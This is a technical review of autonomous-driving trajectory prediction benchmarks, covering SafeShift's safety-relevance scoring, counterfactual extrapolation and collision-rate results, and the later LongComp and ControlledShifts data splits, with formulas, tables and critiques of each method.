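The weights come from *An Automated Analysis Framework for Trajectory Datasets* (Glasmacher, Krajewski and Eckstein, 2022), which describes a tool for finding interesting situations in drone recordings. They are set relative to a time headway of 1 s, which is worth one point. A time to collision of 2 s and a required braking of 5 m/s² are also worth one point each. In the earlier example, a car at 15 m/s follows 20 m behind another at 10 m/s. The headway adds 0.75, the time to collision 0.5 and the required braking about 0.1,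 for a total of about 1.4. If the car in front is standing still, the headway still adds 0.75, but the time to collision adds 1.5 and the required braking 1.1, for a total of about 3.4.

Glasmacher and colleagues concede that such weights tend to be subjective, but they did check part of their system against human judgement. They asked 24 people with a background in automated driving or automotive engineering to rate 20 traffic situations from aerial images. Their interaction score matched the average rating better than a single participant's rating usually did. However, the participants rated how much the road users interacted, not how close they came to a crash.

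To get from road users to scenes, Stoler and colleagues give more weight to those close to a road user that the dataset marks for prediction, then adjust for how many are present. In symbols, this is roughly

$$\mathrm{SceneScore} \propto \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\mathrm{TrajScore}^{(i)}}{d_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of road users in the scene and $d_i$ is the smallest distance between road user $i$ and a marked one. (The distance needs some lower limit, because a marked road user is at distance zero from itself.) The ego vehicle has no special role in this formula, so a near miss between two other cars can put a scene in the test set even if the ego vehicle is far away. Later work centres the score on the ego vehicle instead.

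Dividing by $N$ keeps busy scenes from scoring high just because they are busy. Taken literally, it also lowers the scores of dangerous scenes with many parked cars. If a near miss contributes 10 to the sum, a scene with five road users scores 2. Adding 45 parked cars that contribute nothing lowers the score to 0.2. This could matter for Waymo, where 53.6% of road users are stationary, according to the paper on *trajdata*, a software package for working with several datasets (Ivanovic, Song and colleagues, 2023).

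The SafeShift code repository has files that list the scenes in each split, but the instructions for computing the scores are still to be added. Other researchers can therefore train and test on the same scenes, but to score a new dataset they have to work largely from the paper's description.

### What would have happened without a reaction

Stoler and colleagues also look for conflicts that drivers avoided by reacting early. They use counterfactual extrapolation to estimate what would have happened without the reaction, then score the result. They identify the lanes a road user has been following and describe its position in Frenet coordinates, which are the distance travelled along the lane's centre line and the sideways offset from it. They then hold the velocity constant in these coordinates, so a car on a bend keeps following the bend. Road users without a lane, such as many pedestrians,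 continue in a straight line. Stoler and colleagues compare the extrapolated motion to the behaviour of a distracted driver who ignores everything around the car.

Suppose a car travelling at 12 m/s is 36 m from a point that a cyclist will cross in 3.2 s. In the recording, the driver brakes at 1.5 m/s². The car's arrival time $t$ then satisfies

$$12t - \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5)\,t^2 = 36,$$

which gives $t = 4.0$ s. The cyclist has been gone for 0.8 s by then. Without braking, the car would have arrived after $36/12 = 3.0$ s, only 0.2 s before the cyclist. The inverse of the gap rises from $1/0.8 = 1.25$ to $1/0.2 = 5$, so extrapolation makes this part of the score four times as high.

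This example compares the times at which the two road users actually arrive, or would have arrived. Glasmacher and colleagues instead recalculate the arrival times at every time step, assuming both road users keep their current speed along the paths they later took. By that definition, the recording reaches 5 without extrapolation, because the car is 3.0 s from the crossing point just before it brakes. Time to collision and required braking are based on similar assumptions, so the ordinary measures already capture some of what would have happened without a reaction.

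Extrapolation should add most when a driver stops short of the crossing point and the recording ends before the car moves again. The recorded paths never meet, so there is no conflict point from which to calculate a gap. The extrapolated path continues through the crossing and creates a conflict point.

It also matters whose path the extrapolation replaces. If both road users keep their speed, some conflicts disappear. Suppose two cars are driving at 12 m/s with a gap of 24 m, and the front one brakes at 3 m/s² until it stops. If neither car had braked, the gap would have stayed at 24 m. But if only the second driver had failed to brake, the cars would have touched after 4 s. Stoler and colleagues therefore use an asymmetric score: they extrapolate road user $i$'s path and compare it with the recorded paths of all the others, then repeat this for each road user. The final score of a road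 user is the higher of the asymmetric score and the score from the recording:

$$\mathrm{TrajScore}_{\mathrm{AC}}^{(i)} = \max\left(\mathrm{TrajScore}_{\mathrm{AS}}^{(i)},\ \mathrm{TrajScore}_{\mathrm{GT}}^{(i)}\right).$$

AS stands for asymmetric, GT for ground truth (the recorded paths), and AC for asymmetric combined.

One drawback is that the imaginary distracted driver also ignores traffic lights. A car that stops at a red light while others cross in front of it should get a high score, because driving on would have taken it into the cross traffic. So should every car that stops behind another in a queue. Some of the top 20% is therefore probably routine driving in places where inattention would be dangerous, rather than near misses.

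### Three ways to divide the same scenes

Stoler and colleagues divided about 170,000 Waymo scenes in three ways, with roughly 135,000 for training and validation and 35,000 for testing. The first split is random, so the test scenes resemble the training scenes. The second holds out clusters of scenes with similar roads and motion. The third holds out the 20% of scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores and divides the rest randomly between training and validation.

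The clustered split follows *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization* (Ye, Zhou and Wang, 2023). Ye and colleagues described each recording in the first Argoverse dataset by 21 features, such as how sharply the lane bends. They reduced these to two numbers with principal component analysis, then sorted the recordings into ten groups with k-means clustering. They trained five predictors on seven of the groups and held out the other three, which together contain about 66,000 recordings.

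All five predictors did worse on the held-out groups. The final error of HiVT, a transformer-based predictor, rose from 1.21 m to 1.38 m over a three-second horizon, counting the best of six guesses. LaneGCN, a network built around the lane map, had the smallest percentage increase, from 1.10 m to 1.16 m. A simple baseline called NN + map had the lowest average error on familiar groups, but its final error rose from 1.39 m to 3.75 m on the held-out ones.

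Ye and colleagues then gave the predictors Frenet coordinates. In these coordinates, a car that follows a lane at constant speed moves steadily along the centre line at a constant offset from it, whether the road is straight or curved, so a predictor has less to learn about road shape. HiVT's error fell from 1.38 m to 1.26 m on the held-out groups and rose slightly, from 1.21 m to 1.24 m, on familiar groups. Since the held-out recordings were the same before and after the change, this suggests that most of HiVT's original loss of accuracy came from unfamiliar road shapes, and that the recordings themselves were not much harder.

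The clustered and score-based splits each divide scenes by many properties at once. Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025), in *LongComp*, later criticised both kinds as "highly entangled", because it is hard to tell which property caused a change in the results.

### Collisions double while the distance error stays the same

Stoler and colleagues tested the predictors MTR, which led Waymo's public leaderboard at the time, and A-VRNN, a recurrent network they modified to pool information about neighbouring road users. They averaged the results over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. In the table, FDE is the best-of-K error in metres, and the collision rate is the average number of collisions per predicted path. The validation scenes resemble the training scenes, and the test scenes are the held-out ones.

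| Split | Paths | FDE, validation | FDE, test | Collision rate, validation | Collision rate, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Recorded | – | – | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Random | MTR | 1.58 | 1.59 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Random | A-VRNN | 4.63 | 4.67 | 0.057 | 0.058 |
| Clustered | Recorded | – | – | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Clustered | MTR | 1.50 | 1.55 | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| Clustered | A-VRNN | 4.59 | 4.70 | 0.062 | 0.049 |
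| By score | Recorded | – | – | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| By score | MTR | 1.59 | 1.59 | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| By score | A-VRNN | 5.26 | 5.55 | 0.042 | 0.099 |

On the score-based split, MTR's final error is 1.59 m in both sets, and its average error rises only from 0.72 m to 0.74 m. But its predicted collision rate rises from 0.044 to 0.100, or from about one collision per 23 predicted paths to one per ten. Someone who looked only at the distance errors would conclude that MTR handles risky scenes about as well as ordinary ones.

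On the clustered split, MTR's final error rises by 3% while its collision rate falls by 15%, and A-VRNN shows the same pattern. Stoler and colleagues suspect that this is because the clustering does not account for safety. The recorded paths also make fewer contacts in the held-out clusters, which suggests that these scenes offer fewer opportunities to collide.

A-VRNN's final error on the riskiest scenes is 5.55 m, 3.5 times MTR's, but the two predictors have almost the same collision rate, 0.099 and 0.100. On the random split, A-VRNN has slightly fewer collisions than MTR, despite being less accurate.

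Part of the explanation is that the distance error counts only the predicted path closest to the recording, while the collision rate counts all of them. If MTR predicts one path that ends within 1.6 m of the correct end point and several others that run through a passing cyclist, those others don't affect its distance error. Spreading predictions widely lowers the distance error but may raise the collision rate. The results therefore show that the best-of-K distance error is a poor guide to collisions among all the predicted paths, but not that the accuracy of any single path is unrelated to its collisions.

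The choice of comparison path also matters. Stoler and colleagues took their collision measure from *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi, 2020), a study of pedestrians that distinguishes two kinds of predicted collision. In the first, a pedestrian's predicted path meets the predicted path of another pedestrian, and in the second, it meets another's recorded path. Modelling how pedestrians avoid each other greatly reduced collisions of the first kind but had little effect on the second. The Social Force model, which simulates pedestrians with hand-written rules, had collision rates of 0% and 13.1%, while a neural network that ignored neighbours had rates of 13.6% and 14.8%.

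SafeShift uses the second kind. A predicted path can count as a collision even if it is physically sensible, because others might have behaved differently if the road user had taken it. In the example with the cyclist, a predictor might give the car one path with braking and one without. The path without braking could count as a collision, even though a distracted driver would take it and knowing about it would help a planner.

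The score-based split also builds in some increase in the collision rate. The asymmetric score selects scenes where a road user that kept its speed would come close to the recorded paths of others, and the collision rate counts how often predicted paths meet those recorded paths. A predictor is therefore more likely to produce a collision in the selected scenes than in the others if even one of its guesses resembles driving on at constant speed. The experiment also does not separate the effect of unfamiliar scenes from that of harder ones, because Stoler and colleagues give no result on the riskiest 20% for a predictor whose training included such scenes.

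### Contacts in the recordings themselves

Even the recorded paths "collide" more than three times as often in the riskiest scenes as in the validation scenes (a rate of 0.017 compared with 0.005). Stoler and colleagues do not say what these contacts are, but work on other datasets and on Waymo's own tracks suggests that few are real crashes.

Ivanovic and colleagues looked for overlapping outlines of road users in several datasets, including Waymo's. They concluded that the traffic was almost free of collisions, apart from rare cases such as a minor accident in the INTERACTION dataset. Overlaps usually meant that the annotated outlines were wrong. The evidence for this is that INTERACTION, which drones recorded from above, had a vehicle overlap rate orders of magnitude lower than datasets from sensors on cars. Errors in Waymo's data come from sensor noise, hidden road users and Waymo's smoothing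 of the tracks, according to *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025).

Pedestrians cause another kind of false contact. Ivanovic and colleagues point out that people get into and out of cars and walk in close groups, so their outlines can overlap without any accident. *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* (2023) found the same problem with a distance-based measure, which sometimes counted people walking together as colliding.

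The test for contact can also produce false collisions. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) examined a common method that divides the road into grid cells and marks those that contain an obstacle. About 2% of the ego vehicle's recorded paths appeared to hit something, because a vehicle passing close to an obstacle could share a cell with it. In one example, the false collision appeared with 0.5 m cells and disappeared with 0.1 m cells.

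Such contacts would be more common in the top 20% for at least two reasons. Stoler and colleagues observe that these scenes contain many more pedestrians and cyclists moving alongside vehicles, so small position errors are more likely to produce an overlap. The score also selects for tracking errors, because overlaps are one of its features and two outlines that wrongly touch can give a time to collision near zero, whose inverse is very large.

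Glasmacher and colleagues found this problem in their own scores. Two of the ten most interactive situations in a set of German drone recordings were falsely detected collisions. Four of the ten situations with the highest relevance score, which combines interaction with how unusual the behaviour is, came from wrong detections and false collisions. They limit how many points each measure can contribute so that such errors do not dominate the score. Stoler and colleagues apply no thresholds to their features. If that means they also dropped these limits, a single falsely detected collision could put a harmless scene in the test set.

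A simple correction is to subtract the rate for recorded paths from the rate for predicted ones. For MTR, this leaves an excess of $0.044 - 0.005 = 0.039$ on the validation scenes and $0.100 - 0.017 = 0.083$ on the riskiest. For A-VRNN, the excess rises from 0.037 to 0.082. Both excesses still more than double, so false contacts in the recordings cannot explain most of the rise.

However, the subtraction is only approximate. If Waymo's outlines of two cars are so large that they overlap in the recording, a prediction that follows the recorded path closely will probably contain the same false collision. A prediction that puts one of the cars elsewhere may avoid that false collision but produce another. Oversized outlines can also turn a predicted near miss into a collision when the recorded paths do not touch.

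### How much the extrapolation adds

To test whether counterfactual extrapolation was worthwhile, Stoler and colleagues built five score-based splits and trained MTR separately on each. The splits differ in whether the scores are based on the recorded paths, the extrapolated paths, or both.

| Score | FDE, validation | FDE, test | Collision rate, validation | Collision rate, test | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
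| Recorded paths only | 1.57 | 1.64 | 0.041 | 0.088 | 115% |
| All paths extrapolated | 1.61 | 1.55 | 0.046 | 0.097 | 111% |
| Higher of the two above | 1.60 | 1.59 | 0.048 | 0.098 | 104% |
| Asymmetric | 1.61 | 1.58 | 0.044 | 0.099 | 125% |
| Higher of asymmetric and recorded | 1.59 | 1.59 | 0.044 | 0.100 | 127% |

The full version has the highest collision rate and the largest increase. Stoler and colleagues take this as confirmation that extrapolation finds risks that are not visible in the recorded paths. But the score from recorded paths alone already produces an increase of 115%, so most of the effect does not depend on extrapolation. This is consistent with the fact that the ordinary surrogate measures already assume constant speed.

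The four versions with extrapolation have test collision rates between 0.097 and 0.100, too close to rank with confidence. Stoler and colleagues report one result per version and don't report the variation between training runs. In Kothari and colleagues' pedestrian experiments, collision rates against recorded paths had a standard deviation of up to 5% of their value over five runs, which is more than the spread between these four versions. The variation may be smaller with Waymo's larger test sets.

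MTR's final distance error clearly rises only on the split from recorded paths, by 4%, and it falls by 4% when the score extrapolates every path. This is probably because the recorded score gives points for hard acceleration, jerk and unusual paths, which make the future hard to predict. An extrapolated path keeps a constant speed and has almost none of these. It can still earn points for high speed or for passing close to others, which may happen in scenes where the motion is easy to predict. Extrapolation therefore makes the test set riskier by the collision measure without increasing the distance error.

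### Training predictors to avoid collisions

Stoler and colleagues also tried to reduce the collisions, with three changes to training. The first gives risky road users more weight. If $\ell_i$ is the usual training loss for road user $i$, a measure of how wrong its prediction is, the new loss over a batch of $N$ road users is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i \cdot \mathrm{TrajScore}_{\mathrm{AC}}^{(i)} .$$

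If two road users have the same loss but scores of 4 and 1, the first has four times as much influence on what the network learns.

The second change gives the predictor a risk score as an extra input. Stoler and colleagues use the version that extrapolates every road user's motion, because it depends only on the observed history. The asymmetric score can't be used because it requires the recorded futures of the other road users.

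The third change is a collision loss, which trains the predictor to give the highest probability to the path that collides least with the recorded futures of other agents. MTR already has a loss that favours the path closest to the recording, so the two losses can favour different paths.

For comparison, SafeShift also tests Ye and colleagues' Frenet coordinates. The table below gives distance errors in metres for the riskiest 20% of scenes. "Scores" means the weighted loss and the extra input together.

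| Predictor | Change | ADE, test | FDE, test | Collision rate, validation | Collision rate, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | None | 0.74 | 1.59 | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| MTR | Frenet coordinates | 0.75 | 1.59 | 0.043 | 0.099 |
| MTR | Scores only | 0.74 | 1.61 | 0.046 | 0.103 |
| MTR | Collision loss only | 0.88 | 1.92 | 0.038 | 0.093 |
| MTR | Scores and collision loss | 0.89 | 1.91 | 0.037 | 0.086 |
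| A-VRNN | None | 2.13 | 5.55 | 0.042 | 0.099 |
| A-VRNN | Frenet coordinates | 2.23 | 5.73 | 0.041 | 0.103 |
| A-VRNN | Scores and collision loss | 1.91 | 4.94 | 0.039 | 0.093 |

Frenet coordinates made almost no difference to MTR, and A-VRNN had 4% more collisions when it used them. Stoler and colleagues suggest that lane coordinates are a poor fit for pedestrians and cyclists, who often move outside lanes. Even cars that follow their lanes perfectly can collide at junctions. The method was also designed to make curved and straight roads look alike, whereas the score-based split selects mainly for conflicts between road users. And this was a weaker version of the method, because Stoler and colleagues had to keep the ordinary coordinates alongside the Frenet ones to get reasonable results, so the networks could still use the ordinary ones.

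The three changes together reduced collisions on the riskiest scenes by 14% for MTR and 6% for A-VRNN. The paper gives the average, 10%, as its main result. MTR also became considerably less accurate. Its average error rose from 0.74 m to 0.89 m and its final error from 1.59 m to 1.91 m, both by 20%, and its mean average precision fell from 0.30 to 0.22. Stoler and colleagues call this a slight decrease in performance and attribute it to the conflict between MTR's two confidence losses. A-VRNN became more accurate, but its final error was still almost 5 m.

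The collision loss seems to account for most of the reduction in collisions and nearly all of the increase in average error. By itself, it reduced MTR's collisions by 7% and raised the average error to 0.88 m. The scores alone raised collisions by 3%, but adding them to the collision loss doubled the reduction to 14%. The scores may help only when the network is also trained to avoid collisions, but with one result per version, chance could also explain the pattern.

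The changes led both predictors to predict fewer collisions on validation and risky scenes alike, but did not make them more robust to risky scenes in particular. MTR's collisions fell by 16% on the validation scenes and by 14% on the riskiest ones, so its collision rate on the riskiest scenes stayed at 2.3 times the rate on the validation scenes. A-VRNN's ratio stayed at 2.4.

Fewer predicted collisions are not necessarily better for the ego vehicle either. The ego vehicle's recorded path is in every Waymo scene, so the collision loss can teach a predictor to expect other road users to keep out of its way. For example, an oncoming car may turn left across the ego vehicle's lane. If the predictor lowers the probability of the turn because it would end in a collision, the planner has less reason to slow down. The lower probability is usually right because most drivers wait, but it is wrong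 when the other driver has not noticed the ego vehicle. The counterfactual extrapolation was meant to represent this kind of inattention.

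## Holding out other kinds of scene: combinations, background traffic and road layouts

SafeShift's riskiest scenes differ from its training scenes in many ways at once. Two later projects from the same university, Carnegie Mellon, tried to control these differences more closely. *LongComp*, which Stoler and colleagues released in November 2025, holds out certain combinations of a road user's own situation and the traffic around it. *ControlledShifts*, which Navarro and colleagues released in August 2026, divides one collection of scenes in three ways: by background traffic, by danger to the ego vehicle and by road layout.

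### Two descriptions of each road user

*LongComp* is based on a test from image labelling, in which researchers leave some pairs of object and attribute out of training and check whether the model can still recognise them. For example, a model trained on pictures of wet dogs, dry dogs and wet cats should also recognise a dry cat. For traffic, Stoler and colleagues pair an "ego context" with a "social context", where "ego" means whichever road user the model is predicting, not the autonomous vehicle.

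The ego features cover the road user's speed, acceleration, curvature and lane, whether it keeps to the speed limit, and its distance from stop signs, crosswalks, traffic lights and speed bumps. The social features cover moving road users within 50 m. Stoler and colleagues sort these by geometry, such as ahead, behind, head-on or crossing from the left. They then record the closing speed, the point where the two road users would come closest if both kept their velocity, and the difference in their arrival times at that point.

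All these features come from the map and the 1.1 seconds of observed history, so two road users with the same map and history are always on the same side of the split, whatever they do next. The split therefore changes which situations occur in training, $P(x)$, but not what tends to follow from them, $P(y \mid x)$. SafeShift's score depends on the recorded future, so splitting by it can change both.

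The features add up to 346 numbers for the ego context and 1,443 for the social context. Stoler and colleagues compress each description to 16 numbers using autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress an input and then reconstruct it. K-means clustering then sorts the compressed descriptions into 11 ego contexts and 11 social contexts, separately for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. This gives 121 possible combinations for each type of road user.

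Stoler and colleagues check the clusters with the silhouette score. For one road user it is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means well-separated clusters, and 0 means that the road user sits on a border. The averages ranged from 0.31 to 0.50, which Stoler and colleagues consider reasonably well structured. At 0.31, though, a typical road user is only about a third closer to its own cluster than to the next one. Some held-out road users will therefore have close neighbours in the training set, which makes the test easier than the word "unseen" suggests.

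### Unseen combinations and unseen contexts

Stoler and colleagues choose which contexts to hold out by averaging the Kalman difficulty of the road users in each one, measured at two, four and six seconds. In the open-world setting, they hold out the most difficult ego context and the most difficult social context completely, then the next most difficult, and so on until the test set is large enough. Every test example therefore has at least one context that never occurs in training.

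The closed-world setting starts the same way but returns half of each held-out context's combinations to training. Suppose one ego context is "turning left at speed". The training set might include it with an empty road and with a car following behind, but not with a pedestrian crossing ahead or an oncoming car. Those last two combinations appear in the test set, although the training set includes pedestrians and oncoming cars in other situations.

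*LongComp* calls its contexts safety-informed because the features include closing speeds and conflict points. But it selects contexts for the test set by how difficult they are to predict, and a path can be hard to predict without being dangerous. It also doesn't report a predicted collision rate, so we can't tell from its results whether unfamiliar combinations lead to more collisions.

Both test sets are about 20% more difficult than their validation sets by the Kalman measure. To keep easy cases from dominating the results, Stoler and colleagues use the difficulty classes of Feng and colleagues: easy (a Kalman difficulty below 30 m), medium (30 to 50 m) and hard (50 to 100 m). They average the error within each class, then average over the classes:

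$$E_{\text{balanced}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(E_{\text{easy}} + E_{\text{medium}} + E_{\text{hard}}\right).$$

If 90% of paths are easy with an error of 2 m, 8% are medium with 5 m and 2% are hard with 8 m, the ordinary average error is 2.4 m and the balanced average is 5 m. Balanced averaging is probably one reason MTR's final error is above 4 m here, compared with 1.59 m in SafeShift. Another is that Stoler and colleagues scaled MTR down to 2.5 million parameters and used about 500,000 road users from a fifth of the Waymo data.

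Balancing removes only differences between classes. The easy class ranges from cars that hold their speed to cars that end up 29 m from where the filter predicted, so an easy test path can still be much harder than an easy validation path.

The table gives the balanced errors for the best of six paths. "Modified" is MTR with two additions, a gating network and a difficulty-prediction head. ADE and FDE are in metres.

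| Setting | Predictor | ADE, seen | ADE, unseen | FDE, seen | FDE, unseen | Brier-FDE, seen | Brier-FDE, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | MTR | 2.11 | 2.11 | 4.63 | 4.99 | 5.12 | 5.47 |
| Closed-world | Modified | 2.05 | 2.11 | 4.41 | 4.84 | 4.89 | 5.32 |
| Open-world | MTR | 1.97 | 2.12 | 4.33 | 5.15 | 4.82 | 5.65 |
| Open-world | Modified | 1.94 | 2.06 | 4.28 | 5.01 | 4.77 | 5.49 |

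For unmodified MTR, the three errors rise by an average of 5.0% in the closed world and 14.7% in the open world. Brier-FDE consists mostly of FDE, so these averages count the final error almost twice. In the closed world, the average error along the path hardly changes.

Stoler and colleagues conclude that the type of novelty matters, since the two test sets are about equally difficult relative to their validation sets. The absolute errors support this less strongly. MTR's final error on unseen road users is 4.99 m in the closed world and 5.15 m in the open world, a difference of only 3%. The errors on seen examples differ more, at 4.63 m in the closed world and 4.33 m in the open world. The closed-world setting returns some of the most difficult contexts to training and validation, which probably makes its seen examples harder and the gap between its seen and unseen errors smaller.

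### A gating network and a difficulty head

Stoler and colleagues insert their two additions between MTR's encoder, which builds the internal representation of a scene, and its decoder. The first is a set of 36 small network modules in three layers of twelve. A gating network receives the compressed ego and social descriptions and sets the weight of each module's output. When a familiar ego context appears with a social context it was not paired with in training, the gating network can, in principle, combine modules that the model learned from other pairings.

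The second addition is a difficulty-prediction head, a single layer that estimates the Kalman difficulty at two, four and six seconds from the network's internal representation. This encourages the network to represent whether a road user is likely to depart from its current motion. Together the two additions contain fewer than 100,000 parameters.

Stoler and colleagues report that the modified model cuts the gap from 5.0% to 2.8% in the closed world and from 14.7% to 11.5% in the open world. But they measure these gaps from the unmodified model's errors on seen examples, and the modified model's errors on those examples are 4.0% lower in the closed world and 1.2% lower in the open world. Measured from its own seen errors, the modified model's gap is about 7.2% in the closed world, which is larger than the original gap, and about 12.8% in the open world, which is smaller.

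The modifications therefore reduce errors on unseen road users, which is what matters for driving, with final error falling by 3% in both settings. In the closed world, however, they help more with familiar combinations than with new ones, so there is little evidence that the model has learned to combine known elements in new ways.

Tests of each addition alone support this. In the closed world, the gap by the paper's measure is 2.4% with the difficulty head alone, slightly smaller than with both additions, and 4.0% with the gating network alone. In the open world, neither addition alone reduces the gap much. It is 14.3% with the gating network and 15.3% with the difficulty head, compared with 11.5% with both. With only one result per version, differences of a percentage point or less may be due to chance.

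### One scene on both sides of the split

*LongComp* assigns individual road users to the training or test set, because road users in the same scene can be in very different contexts. One scene can therefore appear in both sets. For example, if a car and a cyclist meet at a junction and the dataset marks both for prediction, the car may go into the training set and the cyclist into the test set.

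During training, the model then receives the junction's map and the cyclist's observed history as input, and learns to predict what the car did next. If the car braked to let the cyclist pass, the model has learned from the car's side of the interaction before it is tested on the cyclist's. If the version of MTR in *LongComp* also learns to forecast other road users, as QCNet and Forecast-MAE do, it may even have trained on the cyclist's recorded future.

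This overlap could make the errors on unseen road users too low. It does not necessarily make the gap too small, because Stoler and colleagues split the remaining examples at random between training and validation, so validation road users may also share scenes with training ones. They prevent a different leak by retraining the autoencoders on only the training examples before the gating network uses them.

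A stricter test would exclude from training every scene that contains a test road user, but this would remove much of the training data. If each scene had four marked road users and the test set held a random fifth of all marked road users, 59% of scenes would contain at least one test road user. The actual share would probably be lower, since road users in the same scene often have similar contexts.

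### Three ways to divide 45,000 scenes

*ControlledShifts* avoids this problem by dividing whole scenes. Navarro and colleagues describe each re-split by two functions. A characterisation function $c$ turns a scene $s$ into a description $c(s)$, which may be a single number or a long list of numbers. A splitting function $f$ then uses the description to assign the scene to the seen part, for training and validation, or the unseen part, for testing. In SafeShift, $c$ is the safety-relevance score and $f$ holds out the top-scoring 20% of scenes. In the clustered split that SafeShift used for comparison, $c$ describes roads and motion and $f$ holds out whole clusters.

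Navarro and colleagues apply three pairs of functions to the same set of about 45,000 Waymo scenes. Each pair splits the scenes into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% (about 6,750 scenes) for testing. A fourth split, Uniform, is random.

BackgroundAgents uses labels from an earlier benchmark, CausalAgents, in which human annotators marked the road users that affect the ego vehicle's behaviour. All others count as background. The characterisation function counts the background road users in each scene, and the splitting function holds out the 15% of scenes with the most. Navarro and colleagues then delete the background road users from these test scenes but leave the training scenes as recorded. A predictor that has learned to ignore irrelevant traffic should predict just as accurately without it.

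EgoSafeShift holds out the 15% of scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores. Unlike SafeShift, it calculates them from the ego vehicle's perspective.

Environments uses only the map. Navarro and colleagues convert each road layout to a graph, a network of connected points, and describe it with NetLSD, which calculates how heat would spread through the graph. The amount of heat remaining at its starting points depends on local connections after a short time and on the whole layout after a long time. They sort the descriptions into ten clusters and hold out the clusters with the highest silhouette scores, because these differ most clearly from the rest. The held-out maps are simpler than the training maps. They show mainly long parallel corridors with few crossing points, whereas many training maps have large junctions and car parks.

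The test sets overlap little. Navarro and colleagues measure overlap by dividing the number of scenes that two sets share by the number that appear in either. Two random 15% samples would score about 8%. Environments scores 9% with each of the other two, so it is close to independent of them. BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift score only 1%, so they share about 2% of their scenes, compared with the 15% expected by chance. Scenes with a lot of background traffic therefore rarely get high safety-relevance scores, perhaps because that score is divided by the number of road users.

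### Changes to the safety-relevance score

The EgoSafeShift scores build on *ScenarioCharacterization*, a toolkit that Navarro and colleagues also released in August 2026. SafeShift's code was written for Waymo's data format, but the toolkit converts each dataset to a common format, then extracts features, calculates scores and plots the results the same way for all of them. Navarro and colleagues demonstrate it on Waymo, Argoverse 2 and nuPlan.

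The toolkit keeps the structure of the original score but changes much of its content.

| | Original SafeShift score | *ScenarioCharacterization* |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | No limits | A limit for each feature |
| Weights | Taken from earlier work on drone recordings | Recalibrated to the dataset |
| Unusual paths | Distance from typical movements | Type of path and Kalman difficulty among the features |
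| Pedestrians and cyclists | No extra weight | Higher weight for interactions with them |
| Pairs of road users | All pairs | All pairs, or only those with the ego vehicle |
| Failure to react | Constant speed along the lane, as part of the score | Constant velocity, as a separate test |

The limits address the false collisions that could dominate the original score. If tracking errors put two cars 5 cm apart while one approaches the other at 3 m/s, the required braking is $3^2/(2 \times 0.05) = 90$ m/s², far more than any car can achieve. The toolkit caps this at 20 m/s², which fewer than 5% of the ego vehicle's interactions reach. The false conflict still gets the maximum score for that feature, but it can no longer outweigh everything else in the scene.

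On Waymo data, Navarro and colleagues found that the difference between a road user's speed and the speed limit indicates something about how a car is being driven, but for pedestrians and cyclists it mostly reflects the limit itself. Someone walking at a normal 5 km/h beside a fast road is far below the limit.

The separate test, which the toolkit calls a probe, simulates one road user failing to react. It replaces that road user's future trajectory with constant-velocity motion and recalculates the interaction score. It does this for the ego vehicle and each of the other road users in turn, and keeps the change that raises the score most, provided the increase is large enough. The scorer can optionally use the result.

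SafeShift extrapolates along the lane, whereas constant velocity ordinarily means motion in a straight line. For a car driving at 10 m/s round a bend with a radius of 50 m, the straight-line prediction would be about 9 m from the car's true position after three seconds, possibly in the oncoming lane. Some of the conflicts that the probe finds on curved roads may therefore come from the extrapolation rather than from a plausible lapse of attention.

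Among 5,000 scenes from each dataset, the most critical change was to the ego vehicle's motion in 34.4% of Waymo scenes, 28.3% of Argoverse 2 scenes and 19.7% of nuPlan scenes. A change to another road user was the most critical in 36% to 40% of scenes in every dataset. Navarro and colleagues suggest that Waymo's denser vehicle traffic explains its higher figure for the ego vehicle. nuPlan's low figure might also be partly due to its shorter scenes, which last 6 seconds compared with Waymo's 9.1 and leave less time for a conflict to develop. Scene length cannot explain why Waymo's figure is higher than Argoverse 2's, because Argoverse 2 has the longest scenes.

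### Distance errors and collisions change separately

Navarro and colleagues trained five predictors on each split of *ControlledShifts*: AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer, a reduced MTR with 27.2 million parameters, and a naive model that receives no information about the map or other road users. The table gives the average percentage change from validation to test scenes, both with the naive model, as in the paper, and without it.

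| Split | minFDE, all five | minFDE, without naive | Collision rate, all five | Collision rate, without naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% | +0.8% |
| BackgroundAgents | +21.1% | +23.3% | −21.9% | −24.3% |
| EgoSafeShift | +10.9% | +12.9% | +25.6% | +30.0% |
| Environments | +13.0% | +17.4% | −5.4% | −4.9% |

EgoSafeShift has the smallest increase in distance error of the three shifted splits and is the only one where collisions rise. SafeShift found a similar but much stronger contrast between the two measures. There, MTR's collisions rose by 127% and its final error did not change, whereas on EgoSafeShift collisions rise by 27.5% and final error by 10.6%. This difference could have several causes, because the two experiments count collisions differently and use different amounts of data, different scores and different versions of MTR. For example, if the new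 score includes Kalman difficulty, it would select scenes that are harder to predict as well as riskier.

On BackgroundAgents, collisions fall at least partly because Navarro and colleagues deleted most of the traffic from the test scenes, leaving fewer road users to hit. On Environments, the straight corridors have fewer crossing paths, as the held-out scenes in SafeShift's clustered split probably did. A change in the predicted collision rate therefore depends on both how many chances to collide the held-out scenes contain and how well the predictor performs on them.

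The naive model receives no data on other road users, so deleting them cannot affect it. Its final distance error on BackgroundAgents still rises by 12.3%, compared with 21% to 27% for the other models. The paths in the held-out scenes must therefore be harder to predict from past motion alone, and the missing traffic can explain only part of the other models' increase in error. Scoring the same trained models on these scenes before and after the deletion would separate the two effects, but *ControlledShifts* reports only the results after deletion.

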